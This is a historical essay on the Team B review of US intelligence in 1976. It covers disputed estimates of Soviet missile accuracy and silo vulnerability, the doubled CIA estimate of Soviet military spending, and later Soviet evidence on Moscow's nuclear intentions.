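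A warhead's lethal radius grows with the cube root of its yield, so halving the CEP has the same effect on a silo as multiplying the yield by eight. Edward Teller told the Advisory Board in December 1975, at a meeting documented by the State Department, that the disagreement over Soviet accuracy mattered as much as an eightfold increase in yield. The CEP estimates he was comparing therefore differed by a factor of about two.

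### Estimating accuracy from a distance

The Soviets could compare each test warhead's landing point with its target, but American analysts had to estimate accuracy by watching the flight and judging the quality of the guidance system. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* mentions radar stations in Iran, Turkey and Alaska that had followed Soviet missile tests since the 1950s. In an early National Intelligence Estimate that the State Department has published, the agencies admitted that their data on Soviet CEPs were "far from exact" and that they had relied considerably on analogy with American missiles.

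The data had improved by 1975, but the experts still disagreed. Albert Latter, a physicist who had worked at RAND and written a book with Teller, had devised another method of estimating the SS-9's accuracy. John Foster complained that nobody had disputed the method, yet the estimates did not present it as an alternative. Howard Stoertz, who was in charge of the estimate, answered that the agencies' most knowledgeable analysts had disputed and rejected it, for three reasons that he explained to the Board. He said Foster must have meant that nobody had refuted it, and that the chance of ever doing so with remote sensors was "near zero".

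That was a poor reason to adopt Latter's figure. Data from the same sensors might also have failed to refute a claim that the SS-9 was much less accurate than the agencies estimated. Teller argued more convincingly that the agencies should stop writing about accuracy in the language of rigorous science. Different groups of experts could draw different conclusions from the same evidence, he reasoned, though this applied to Latter's conclusion too.

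Foster also asked why the Soviets would need until 1982 to match the accuracy of the Minuteman II, an older American missile: "What have the Soviets been doing?" Teller suggested asking Charles Stark Draper, the American pioneer of inertial guidance, to guess how accurate Soviet missiles were. Draper could have told them what was technically possible, but his experience with American instruments was a much weaker guide to what Soviet factories could produce. Foster himself came close to mirror-imaging by assuming that Soviet engineers should be able to keep up with American ones.

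CIA's *Briefing on NIE 11-3/8-75* (1975), the published notes for the same meeting, called a growing threat to Minuteman "clearly foreseeable". Stoertz told the Board that the threat to the silos would become major in the early 1980s on the agencies' best estimate, or in about 1977 on their most alarming assumptions. He added that the agencies had assumed that the Soviets would fix the problems with their multiple warheads and that missiles in the field would soon perform almost as well as their design allowed. He thought the agencies had probably overestimated future Soviet capability.

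### What the two panels changed

The Soviet Union began deploying ICBMs with independently targetable warheads in 1974. According to the physicist Pavel Podvig, in *The window of vulnerability that wasn't*, the American agencies agreed at the time that these missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, had a CEP no better than about 470 metres. They thought the next generation might achieve 280 metres in the early 1980s. On these figures, the Soviets probably could not threaten most American silos until the middle or late 1980s.

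The accuracy panel argued that the missiles were more accurate than this. The agencies resisted at first, and a CIA memorandum of 28 December 1976, written a week after that year's estimate, still lists ICBM accuracy among the points on which the two sides differed. But the estimates issued after 1976 generally put the CEP of these missiles at about 400 metres. The agencies had moved towards the panel's view, although the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected a newspaper report that the outsiders had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees".

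The change from 470 to 400 metres raises the expected damage from a two-warhead SS-19 attack from 43% to 54%. Podvig does not consider this significant in itself, because a great many American missiles would still survive, but the change mattered because of what American intelligence saw next.

The air defence panel studied whether American bombers could get through to their targets. The agencies had long found Soviet air defences extensive but weak against American methods of attack, and they were puzzled that Moscow spent so much on them. CIA historians attribute the spending to the Soviets' need to defend against aircraft based in Europe, the Middle East and Asia as well. The panel disagreed with the official view of how well these defences worked at low altitude, where American bombers were to fly. Foster had already argued that to have high confidence in their defences, the Soviets needed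 only an airborne warning aircraft, whose radar can look down on low-flying bombers.

The public learned of the two technical panels' findings mostly at second hand. The CIA's list of *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*, as archived in 2004, includes only the first of Team B's three volumes, which covers Soviet objectives. Outsiders could therefore read Team B's arguments about Soviet history long before they could examine its arguments about missile guidance.

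### The window of vulnerability

In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. American analysts apparently took them for the new generation they had expected in the early or middle 1980s, and credited them with CEPs of 220 to 280 metres. This brought the danger several years closer. The change in estimated accuracy was also much larger than the one that followed the accuracy panel's work. Reducing the CEP of the SS-19's warhead from 400 to 250 metres raises the damage from a two-warhead attack from 54% to 86%.

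In their 1981 estimate, the agencies thought a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80% of the Minuteman force, rising to about 90% for an attack in the mid-1980s. Writers outside the government often assumed 210 Soviet missiles would be enough to destroy 90%. If each carried ten warheads, as the SS-18 could, that would be 2,100 warheads, or about two per silo.

These figures supported the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period from the early 1980s until the United States could field new missiles later in the decade. In the feared scenario, the Soviets would destroy the Minuteman missiles with part of their ICBM force and keep the rest. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but could not use them to destroy the remaining Soviet missiles in their silos. If he attacked Soviet cities instead, the Soviets would destroy American ones. Knowing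 this, he might not retaliate, and Soviet leaders, expecting him to back down, might take greater risks elsewhere.

Besides accurate missiles, the scenario required Soviet leaders to launch a huge attack that nobody had ever rehearsed at full scale, and then trust an American president not to respond. In 1980 the agencies calculated that American submarines and bombers could each destroy more than 70% of the Soviet Union's economic value. Foster had objected in 1975 that there was no evidence the Soviets would feel uncertain about such an attack. But he had no evidence that they would feel confident either, and they would have suffered the consequences if they had judged wrongly.

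Public debate focused on how to protect American missiles and seldom returned to the supposed accuracy of Soviet ones. During the 1980 presidential campaign, an essay in The New York Review of Books pointed out that nobody had challenged this premise, partly because test results were among the government's most closely guarded secrets. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible and recommended putting the new MX missile in existing Minuteman silos.

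### Podvig's figures from Soviet documents

Soviet evidence on missile accuracy and the threat to American silos became available after the Cold War. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990, kept copies of official documents and notes on Soviet weapons programmes, and these are now at the Hoover Institution. Podvig compared them with interviews and with histories by Soviet missile designers, and published the results in 2008.

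According to these papers, the first versions of the three missiles had CEPs of 650 to 700 metres, and the improved versions had CEPs of about 350 to 430 metres. The Soviets did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and they deployed them in 1988. The table applies the formula to the SS-19's warhead, again assuming a lethal radius of 300 metres and no missile failures.

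| Source of the figure | CEP in metres | Silos destroyed by one warhead each | By two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet papers, first SS-19 | 650 | 14% | 26% |
| American agencies, 1974 | 470 | 25% | 43% |
| American estimates after 1976, first versions | 400 | 32% | 54% |
| American estimates, improved versions (middle of the range) | 250 | 63% | 86% |
| Soviet papers, improved SS-19 (middle of the range) | 390 | 34% | 56% |

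The agencies had overrated the accuracy of the first SS-19 before the accuracy panel met, and the panel's criticism moved their estimate further from the Soviet figure. They then overrated the improved version by much more.

Podvig's own, more detailed calculation used the actual mix of Soviet missiles and assumed that 85% of them would work and that no warhead would be damaged by the explosion of another. He found that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier. When he put the American figures for accuracy and yield into the same model, it reproduced the American results, so the disagreement comes from the figures, not his method.

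American intelligence also overestimated the hardness of Soviet silos, which affected the comparison of what each side would have left after being attacked. American estimates ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 psi. Kataev's papers show that in 1979 only 24% of the silos could withstand 1,500 psi, and 41% could withstand no more than 150. Most of that weakest group were built for 30 psi. An attacker would have needed hardly any accuracy against those, because a 0.4-megaton warhead could destroy one from more than a kilometre away.

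In an estimate completed in January 1979, the agencies projected that by 1988 an attack with two warheads per silo would leave about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silos intact, but only about 17 of 1,000 American ones. Podvig calculates that in 1979 the Soviets could have counted on about 300 surviving ICBMs, roughly 40% fewer than American intelligence believed, and that the number then fell as American missiles improved. He concludes that the window of vulnerability did not exist, and argues from the same papers that Moscow was building mainly to retaliate.

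Most of these figures come from one official's collection. Soviet engineers recorded a maximum error, which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get the CEP. He also had a plot of where individual warheads landed in tests of the improved SS-17, and it gives a CEP of about 400 metres without conversion. Those tests covered about 6,300 kilometres, but a missile would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000 to reach an American silo. Errors usually grow with distance, so correcting for this would probably make the missiles look even less accurate.

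### The CIA's revision of the SS-19

The best independent support for Podvig's figures came from the CIA, more than twenty years before he published them. In July 1985 the journalist Michael Gordon reported in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* that the agency had raised its estimate of the missile's CEP by more than a third, to about 400 metres. A Pentagon official told him that even two warheads now gave "low confidence of killing a silo". The Defense Intelligence Agency dissented in a footnote.

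The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) confirmed the story. Officials told the newspaper that the agencies generally used the same observations of Soviet tests but interpreted them differently. The CIA's new figure lies within the range in Kataev's papers, which the agency did not have. This suggests that data from American sensors were good enough for a roughly correct estimate, but the CIA took about eight years to reach one.

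Some people still thought the Minuteman silos were vulnerable after the revision. American officials continued to believe that the larger SS-18 was accurate enough to destroy them, and it had more than 3,000 warheads, three for every silo. Kataev's papers give the improved SS-18 a CEP of 370 metres and warheads of 0.5 megatons. If 85% of the missiles worked, two such warheads per silo would have destroyed about 58% of the silos, and three would have destroyed about 72%. Sending three to each silo would have used nearly the whole SS-18 force, and some 280 Minutemen would still have survived.

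A reader made a similar objection to Podvig in 2008, on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The reader understood the article's model to mean that two warheads per silo would destroy about 60% of the silos, and suggested that a third would bring the total close to 90%. Someone, apparently Podvig, replied that it would not. The arithmetic supports the reply, since if two warheads per silo destroy 60% of the silos, a third raises this to about 75%, and it takes five to reach 90%. Five warheads for each of 1,000 silos would have used more than three quarters of the 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads that Moscow planned to have in the 1980s. The later warheads would also have had to fly through debris from the earlier explosions.

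The vulnerability of the silos was a matter of degree. Podvig writes that the Soviets never had the capability to destroy "most" of the Minuteman force, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of about 60%. By the mid-1980s they probably could have destroyed more than half of it. They could not have destroyed nearly all of it with a fraction of their missiles, as the "window of vulnerability" argument assumed.

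### How a constructive panel could make the estimate worse

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence praised the technical panels for how they had worked with the agencies, not for getting the right answer, which it could hardly have checked in 1978. Two groups of engineers without access to the Soviet test results can openly question each other's methods, learn from the exchange and still settle on a figure further from the truth.

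The reviewers also looked for errors in only one direction. Foster and Teller, who thought the agencies underrated Soviet accuracy, had helped to propose the exercise, and their Board had helped to choose the panels. Nobody appointed a panel to consider whether the first SS-19 was less accurate than estimated, with a CEP of 650 metres. Even careful reviewers who look only for reasons to think a missile is more accurate will tend to raise its estimated accuracy, because they will miss errors in the other direction.

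The accuracy panel was responsible for only part of the error. The agencies had started with a figure that was too favourable to the Soviets, and they made their larger mistake in 1977, when they misjudged the new tests. The panel may have contributed to that mistake, since analysts who had just accepted that they were underrating Soviet missiles had less reason to doubt a sudden improvement. But no document shows this, and the agencies had made similar forecasts for the next generation of missiles before the panel existed.

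An estimate with best and worst cases, as Foster had earlier requested, would have been more useful. For the missiles deployed in 1976, a range of CEPs from 300 to 700 metres would have included the Soviet figures. Across that range, an attack with two SS-19 warheads per silo would have destroyed between 22 and 75% of the silos. A president who saw that range would have known that the evidence could not show whether his missiles were in danger. The change in the central figure from 470 to 400 metres showed him only that the danger had grown.

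## How a doubled estimate of Soviet military spending was read

In May 1976, three months before Team B first met, George Bush told Congress that the Soviet military had cost 50 to 55 billion roubles in 1975, about twice as much as the CIA had believed. In the second of its ten papers, Team B took the revision as proof that the Soviet economy placed no limit on the build-up. The CIA's economists thought it meant that Soviet arms factories were inefficient. Both sides accepted the new total but disagreed about what a total in roubles measures.

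### Counting weapons, then pricing them

The Soviet government published a defence budget, but it did not show what the military cost. In *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2003) calls it "a transparent lie". Throughout the 1970s the published figure stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles a year while national income kept growing.

To produce its own figure for Soviet military spending, the CIA first estimated how many missiles, ships, tanks, soldiers and other items the Soviet Union bought or maintained each year. It then worked out what each would cost in the United States and added these costs to get a total in dollars. For a total in roubles, it used Soviet prices where it knew them and otherwise converted the dollar price, using a separate ratio for each type of equipment.

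The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) contains figures that give some of these ratios. It puts that year's Soviet spending on interceptor aircraft at 300 million roubles, or $720 million, so the analysts assumed that a rouble bought $2.40 worth of aircraft. They assumed $1.65 for the anti-missile system around Moscow. The CIA expected the whole military, nuclear and space effort to cost at least 21 to 23 billion roubles in 1968.

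The ratios were the weakest part of the method. According to Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), analysts had so few Soviet weapon prices that they took most ratios from civilian goods that used related technology. Their last full survey of those goods used 1955 prices, updated with estimates of later changes. If a rouble really bought only $1.20 worth of interceptors in 1967, the same aircraft would have cost 600 million roubles, but the dollar figure would still have been $720 million because it depended on American costs.

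American officials used the dollar total to compare the size of the Soviet and American military efforts. They used the rouble total to calculate the burden, the military's share of gross national product (GNP), which is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. An error in the ratios used to convert dollars to roubles changes the estimated burden but not the dollar comparison.

Until 1975, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union spent 6 to 8% of its GNP on its military, no larger a share than the United States spent. The CIA also thought the Soviet share had fallen by about half since the mid-1950s.

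### The evidence behind the revision

Other parts of the government doubted these figures before the CIA gave them up. In a paper from the Department of Defense (1975), an official wrote that 10 to 20% of GNP was much more likely. American intelligence had secretly obtained the costs of some Soviet military items, including ships, and these did not match the CIA's prices. Soviet weapons that Israel captured in the 1973 war were more sophisticated than expected. In early 1975 a joint group from the CIA and the DIA raised its estimate of the share of military spending that went on weapons and construction from 20 to 40%. But it lowered its estimates for other items, so the total stayed at about 6% of GNP.

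An analyst from each agency then got permission to look for the Soviet government's own secret figures. They found evidence that the CIA's total for 1970 was about half what it should have been. Team B wrote that the decisive testimony came from a person who had examined that year's military budget in detail. The budget figure was 50 billion roubles. Daniel Graham, who had headed the DIA at the time, told Business Week that officials wanted to "squelch the evidence" until James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, insisted on a review. The CIA later said it would have raised its estimate anyway because it was already updating its prices.

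Business Week compared the CIA's old and new figures for 1975, in billions of roubles:

| Item | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9% |
| Troops' pay, food and kit | 8.5 | 10.5 | 24% |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 | 156% |
| Weapons and military construction | 5.5 | 21.0 | 282% |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 | 91% |

The burden rose to between 11 and 13% of GNP for the years 1970 to 1975.

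### The same tanks at twice the price

If the CIA counted 100 new Soviet tanks and priced them at 1 million roubles each, it would put their total cost at 100 million. If it then learned that each tank cost 2 million, its estimate would double to 200 million, but there would still be 100 tanks. In an economy producing 1,000 million roubles' worth of goods, the tanks would take up 20% of output instead of 10%, leaving 800 million for everything else instead of 900 million. The army would be no stronger than the CIA had thought, but the rest of the country would have less.

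The bill would also have doubled if the CIA had discovered another 100 tanks at the old price. That would have been a larger threat, but the total in roubles would have been the same. An analyst would have to count the tanks to know whether their number or their price had doubled.

The CIA said it had doubled its estimate because it had corrected the price of Soviet military production. Edward Proctor, who headed its analysts, told a congressional subcommittee that this production was "about half as efficient as we thought". On this reading, the revision was bad news for Moscow. Herbert Block, an economist at the State Department, expected it to lower estimates of Soviet economic growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year.

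Team B was more interested in how much the Soviet leaders had been willing to spend. In its report, as released by the CIA, the panel wrote that defence had "an almost absolute first call on available resources" and faced no serious competition from the civilian economy. It expected only technical difficulties and production limits to restrain Soviet strategic forces. The panel argued that estimators who thought the defence burden was light, and that Moscow wanted to reduce it, had therefore forecast too few weapons.

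The panel had good reason to criticise the estimators here. The estimators had named the economy as a restraint in every estimate of Soviet attack forces since 1962, but the panel found no documents to support this. There was good evidence of disputes over resources within the armed forces, for instance between the navy and the army, but no comparable evidence of disputes between the military and civilian sectors. The estimators had also called missile defence potentially the most expensive Soviet programme, but after the ABM Treaty limited it, they never discussed whether Moscow would spend the savings on other weapons.

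The CIA's economists already agreed with part of this. *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*, a CIA paper from April 1975, said that Soviet leaders had not acted as though costs were a major factor in their military decisions. The economists reached this view while they still thought the burden was about 6%, because Moscow had kept funding its programmes when growth was slow.

The doubling added little to Team B's case. It showed that Soviet leaders had spent heavily on the military, but not that they would spend without limit. By the CIA's new figures, the military share of Soviet output was flat or falling between 1970 and 1975, so civilian uses of output were growing at least as fast as military ones. That is hard to reconcile with the military having an almost absolute first claim on resources.

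When the military takes a larger share of GNP, further increases in its spending also use up more of the economy's growth. Suppose GNP grows by 3% a year and military spending by 4.5%. The increase in military spending uses up 9% of the year's GNP growth if the military takes 6% of GNP, and 18% if it takes 12%.

At least one member of the panel, Graham, knew that the revision did not mean the Soviets had changed their behaviour. In a published letter, he quoted an exchange in which Senator William Proxmire asked him whether the Soviet share had shifted or the estimates had been wrong. Graham answered that the estimates had been wrong and that the Soviets had consistently spent 15%.

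The CIA's explanation was also incomplete. If arms factories were half as efficient as the agency had thought, the cost of weapons should have doubled, but the table shows that it almost quadrupled. CIA officials replied that their prices had been furthest off for the most advanced weapons. That is plausible, but the captured equipment suggests that they had also underrated the quality of some weapons. Better-equipped tanks cost more and are more dangerous, even if the number of tanks is unchanged.

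The doubled estimate matters less for the forces Team B was studying. The agencies counted Soviet missile silos and bombers from photographs, so a new rouble price did not raise those counts.

### Slower growth from the mid-1970s

For several years after the revision, the CIA reported steady growth in Soviet military spending. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put growth at 4 to 5% a year from 1970 to 1976. *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* (1978) gave the same rate for the decade to 1977, with spending rising from 35–40 billion roubles to 53–58 billion.

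In September 1983 Proxmire released a report in which the CIA had lowered its estimate. The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA, Pentagon disagree on Soviet arms spending* (1983) reported that the agency now estimated growth of only 2% a year from 1978 to 1981. The DIA saw no slowdown and put growth at 6 to 7% a year over the previous decade.

By March 1986 the two agencies agreed on the slowdown and dated it earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* summarised their joint report to Congress, in which they found that spending had grown by 2% a year from 1974 to 1985, compared with 4% in the decade before. Purchases of weapons had grown by only 1% a year for most of the period. Total spending rose by 24% over those eleven years, compared with the 54% it would have risen at the earlier rate.

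The growth in Soviet spending had probably already slowed when Team B wrote that the civilian economy was unlikely to restrain strategic forces "in the foreseeable future". The panel could not have known this in 1976, and the CIA took years to notice. But the panel had treated high spending as a sign that spending would keep rising, and high spending is weak evidence of future growth.

Slower growth does not prove that the economy was the cause, because technical difficulties or production limits, both of which Team B had allowed for, could also have delayed new weapons. But the slowdown lasted about ten years, a long time for technical trouble alone. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, the political scientist Marc Trachtenberg (2014) writes that the country's economic problems had been clear to its leaders since the late 1960s. He also quotes two scholars who found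 that those leaders had capped the growth of military spending before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

The slowdown also did not mean that the Soviets had stopped arming. A factory that builds 30 Backfires every year has no growth in output, but it still enlarges the fleet. Spending growth later picked up. In April 1989 the CIA and DIA put it at roughly 3% for the previous year, in line with the past several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*.

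### Lee and Rosefielde

Some critics thought the CIA's figures were still too low after the revision. The best known were William Lee, who had worked at the agency for eleven years, and Steven Rosefielde, an economist at the University of North Carolina. They argued that the CIA left items out of its count, missed improvements in Soviet weapons and did not show outsiders how it reached its prices. The agency's record gave them some reason to be suspicious. Business Week could not rule out that the CIA had simply doubled its figures to match the total from the secret source.

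Lee worked from published Soviet statistics. He took the output of the machine-building industry, subtracted what civilian buyers bought, and assumed that the military had bought the rest. Harrison cites a 1937 Soviet document in which officials worried that foreigners could do this, so the idea was a good one. But a small percentage error in either of the large numbers causes a much larger one in the remainder. If industry produces 100 units and civilians buy 80, the military gets 20. If civilians actually buy 76, the military gets 24, so an error of 5% in the civilian figure changes the military figure by 20%.

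Rosefielde started from the American counts of Soviet weapons, as the CIA did, but adjusted the weapons' prices differently for quality. The different methods produced surprisingly close totals. For 1980, the CIA estimated 94 billion roubles and Lee estimated 93 to 106 billion.

They were much further apart on growth. The Heritage Foundation's *The Reagan Defense Budget* cited Lee for the claim that Soviet spending on weapons had risen by 14% a year since 1970. At that rate, spending would have more than quadrupled by 1981. American intelligence could hardly have missed a fourfold rise in the number of new weapons, so most of such an increase must have come from better weapons or higher prices.

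It was hard to tell how much of a price increase reflected better quality and how much was inflation. Suppose a fighter costs 5 million roubles and its successor 8 million. If the new aircraft is 60% better, the higher price is matched by higher quality, but if it is no better, the whole increase is inflation. Lee and Rosefielde accused the CIA of attributing too much of the increase in prices to inflation. They had a point about the captured equipment, but a higher price is not evidence of higher quality, especially in an economy where officials set the prices.

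The two men also drew different conclusions. Rosefielde believed the Soviet Union had substantially overtaken the United States in military strength by the 1980s, and that the Americans were unprepared for war. Lee thought that the Soviet military effort was already at its economic limit, that only the United States could still expand, and that arms control therefore helped Moscow. His argument is hard to reconcile with Team B's view that the economy did not constrain the Soviet military effort, although both men thought the CIA had underestimated Soviet spending.

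### Figures from Soviet sources

In 1989 Gorbachev announced a new figure for defence spending of 77.3 billion roubles. In *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, Harrison judges the new figures "probably better than a half-truth". Two former Soviet officials later gave a figure for 1980 on the same basis. The table compares their figure with other estimates for that year, most of which Harrison collected in his 2003 paper.

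| Source of the figure for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Soviet budget on the 1989 basis | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| The "Konoplev report", as Harrison adjusts it | 138.1 | 22.3% |

The last figure comes from a photocopy that the economist Peter Wiles received, unsolicited, in 1991 or 1992. It looks like a secret Soviet report of January 1981, but many of its items are suspiciously round shares of the total, such as exactly 40% for maintaining the forces and 25% for weapons. Harrison scored the document's authenticity at 21 out of 40, or about even odds that it is genuine.

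These sources show that the published budget was false and that the CIA's old total was too low. Spending would have had to grow by 12% a year to get from the old estimate of 27.5 billion roubles in 1975 to even the 48.9 billion that Soviet officials later admitted for 1980. From these sources, the military's true share of GNP could have been anywhere from 8% to more than 20%.

Part of the problem is that the Soviet military paid artificially low prices. In 1988 it officially spent 34.2 billion roubles on weapons. The economist Dmitri Steinberg, who questioned officials in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, found that subsidies to arms factories and their suppliers brought the real cost to about 78.9 billion. The 7.9% in the table is close to the share the CIA abandoned in 1976, but it excludes these subsidies.

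The subsidies also weaken Team B's inference that Soviet leaders must have been determined to spend so much, because it assumes the leaders knew how much they were spending. Senior Russian military sources said that only four people had access to the true figure, and Gorbachev recalled "two or three", according to the Hoover Institution. Some Western observers suspected that nobody knew it. Hidden costs would help to explain why the economy restrained the military as little as Team B believed. But if leaders could not see what their forces cost, they had not decided that those forces were worth 12% or more of the country's output.

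## What later evidence shows about Soviet intentions

Team B claimed that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, sought superiority over the United States, would strike first if war looked imminent, and would take greater risks as their forces grew. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a government may want more missiles than its rival because it is afraid, and officers may plan to strike first in a war their leaders are desperate to avoid.

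In 1976 Americans had to infer Soviet beliefs about nuclear war from Soviet texts and weapons. From about 1990, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, some of the people who had planned its nuclear forces agreed to answer questions.

### The BDM interviews

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment hired a contractor, BDM, to interview former Soviet officials. Andrew Marshall, who had briefed Team B in 1976, still ran the office. John Hines, a former army officer who had spent about nine years among the government's analysts of the Soviet Union, led the work. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) presents interviews with 21 Soviet officers, officials and analysts and seven Americans. The Pentagon later released the study with some cuts, and Burr and Savranskaya published it with a summary of the findings in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials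 Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence* (2009).

The Soviet witnesses included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, along with staff officers, missile specialists, industrial managers and military analysts. They also included Vitalii Kataev, whose papers on missile accuracy Podvig later used. The most important witness was General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine. His interviews fill about a third of the volume, so the study depends heavily on his memory.

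Some of the witnesses were old and ill, and they were describing decisions from ten to thirty years earlier. They were also talking to a former enemy after their own side had lost, which gave them a reason to present their plans as defensive. The BDM team acknowledged that memory is selective, but argued that interviews can show why officials made a decision, which written records rarely do. Marshall was not entirely satisfied with the study, and Hines left BDM before finishing it.

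However, Team B's opponents did not write the study. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on the same research, Hines (1995) thanks Richard Pipes for helpful comments on earlier drafts and also thanks Fritz Ermarth, another of the experts who had briefed the panel.

### Whether a nuclear war could be won

The former officials told BDM that a Defence Ministry study in 1968 had found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war, even by striking first. At an exercise in 1972, officers told Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when someone asked him to push a button, and asked his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, whether this was definitely an exercise. In 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons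 would be catastrophic. The belief that the country could survive a nuclear war remained part of communist ideology, but according to Burr and Savranskaya, no one in the leadership held it.

Pipes had read Soviet military journals and reached the opposite conclusion. In his 1986 defence of Team B, he argued that the journals expressed official views because they were strictly censored. Contributors wrote that missiles had revolutionised war, because a pre-emptive strike could decide it at once instead of through a slow accumulation of victories. Soviet scientists told Americans more reassuring things at conferences, but Pipes dismissed these as disinformation.

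Pipes was right that official doctrine allowed for a Soviet victory in a nuclear war. But the General Staff's own studies contradicted the doctrine, and the leadership tolerated the contradiction. Team B had thought such a gap between official words and private beliefs almost impossible, but if the testimony is accurate, the gap lasted for more than a decade. Soviet leaders had an obvious reason to maintain it, because admitting that a nuclear war would destroy socialism along with capitalism would have undermined both the ideology and the army's morale.

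Pipes also cited the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to create the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident. In 1975 Sakharov warned that multiple warheads would make a pre-emptive strike advantageous and "relatively safe", but he wrote that this advantage would exist "for either side". He was describing a danger of the technology, which the United States had deployed first, and did not say that Soviet leaders believed they could survive the war that followed.

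Two other sources agree with the BDM witnesses. The American officials whom Hines interviewed, including former Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, generally thought that the Soviets had believed in deterrence, avoided risks and did not see nuclear war as winnable. Garthoff's assessment for the CIA reported no evidence that Soviet leaders had ever thought they could attain the superiority needed to survive and win a nuclear war, though he added that even now nobody can fully resolve the question.

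The evidence therefore counts strongly against Team B's most alarming claim, though most of it is testimony. The witnesses named specific studies and dates, so records in Russian archives could in principle disprove their accounts.

The official 1976 estimate, NIE 11-3/8-76, stated that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States if war occurred, but did not say whether Moscow considered this realistic. The military services dissented, saying that Moscow did. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented, but denied that Soviet leaders saw a war-winning posture "as a practical objective in the foreseeable future". Of the views on record in December 1976, the State Department's comes closest to what the Soviet witnesses later said.

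### Plans to strike first

Soviet officers did prepare to fight a nuclear war, and many of them would have preferred to strike first. Hines found that they felt "profound pessimism" about being able to do so. So they also prepared to launch their missiles on warning of an attack and to retaliate after one.

The BDM team used "first strike" to mean an unprovoked attack and "pre-emption" to mean an attempt to hit an enemy who is already preparing to launch. In the 1960s Grechko and other military leaders wanted to be able to pre-empt because they doubted that their vulnerable missiles would survive an American attack. The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, forbade discussion of pre-emption. According to the interviews, it never became official doctrine but remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

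Team B had written something close to this, that the Soviets would be ready to strike first if war looked imminent. The BDM team criticised American officials for playing down the danger of Soviet pre-emption. In a crisis, an American president who thought pre-emption unlikely might have put forces on alert as a precaution, and Soviet commanders might have mistaken the alert for preparation to attack.

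After German reunification, some analysts studied East German records of Warsaw Pact exercises that included Soviet nuclear strikes, and concluded that the alliance had planned a first strike. This seemed to be better evidence for Team B. The BDM team thought these analysts had mistaken pre-emption for a first strike, because in Soviet and Warsaw Pact plans the other side was always preparing to use nuclear weapons first. These planning assumptions do not establish an aggressive aim, but they are also weak evidence of a defensive one, since an aggressor would also tell its officers that the enemy had started the war.

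The testimony about nuclear weapons on the battlefield is harder to accept. Soviet models predicted that using just 20% of the nuclear weapons in Central Europe would make military operations there impossible. The witnesses said the General Staff therefore saw little use for such weapons in combat, and that officers never produced detailed plans for using them, even when the Kremlin ordered plans. But the Soviet army practiced nuclear strikes in its exercises. The testimony fits the later period better. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, reports that by 1982 large exercises on both sides were almost exclusively conventional.

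Western Europeans had little reason to find this comforting, because the General Staff believed it could win there with conventional forces alone. But that too was a plan for a war and did not mean Moscow intended to start one. In the early 1980s Hines argued that Soviet officers were improving their conventional methods so that, if war came, they could succeed without setting off a nuclear exchange. Some officials in Washington thought he meant the Soviets were preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

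American war plans also allowed for pre-emption. An official history of the plan that took effect in the early 1960s defined pre-emption as launching on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack by the Soviet Union or China. The first version of the plan had 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. A Soviet equivalent of Team B with access to these plans could have used much the same reasoning to argue that American leaders expected to fight and win a nuclear war.

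Pipes began his 1986 article with a statement by Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's Secretary of Defense, that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. Pipes welcomed this as a sign that Washington had abandoned mutual assured destruction. But a Soviet general, like an American official, could think it his duty to prepare to prevail in a nuclear war without wanting one.

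### Superiority and the fear of falling behind

The BDM witnesses confirmed that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, especially in the number of ICBMs. Danilevich said that Soviet planners thought the United States was trying to keep its lead, and that they would end up seriously behind if they failed to overtake it. Team B was therefore right that Moscow wanted more than equality, which the estimators of the 1960s had doubted.

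The panel was much less successful in explaining Soviet motives. Even after the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, its officials did not feel secure. Nearly all the witnesses said they had believed the Americans were preparing a first strike. They based this belief partly on satellite photographs of American missile silos, which looked poorly protected and stood close to one another and to their launch control centres. Soviet commanders reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

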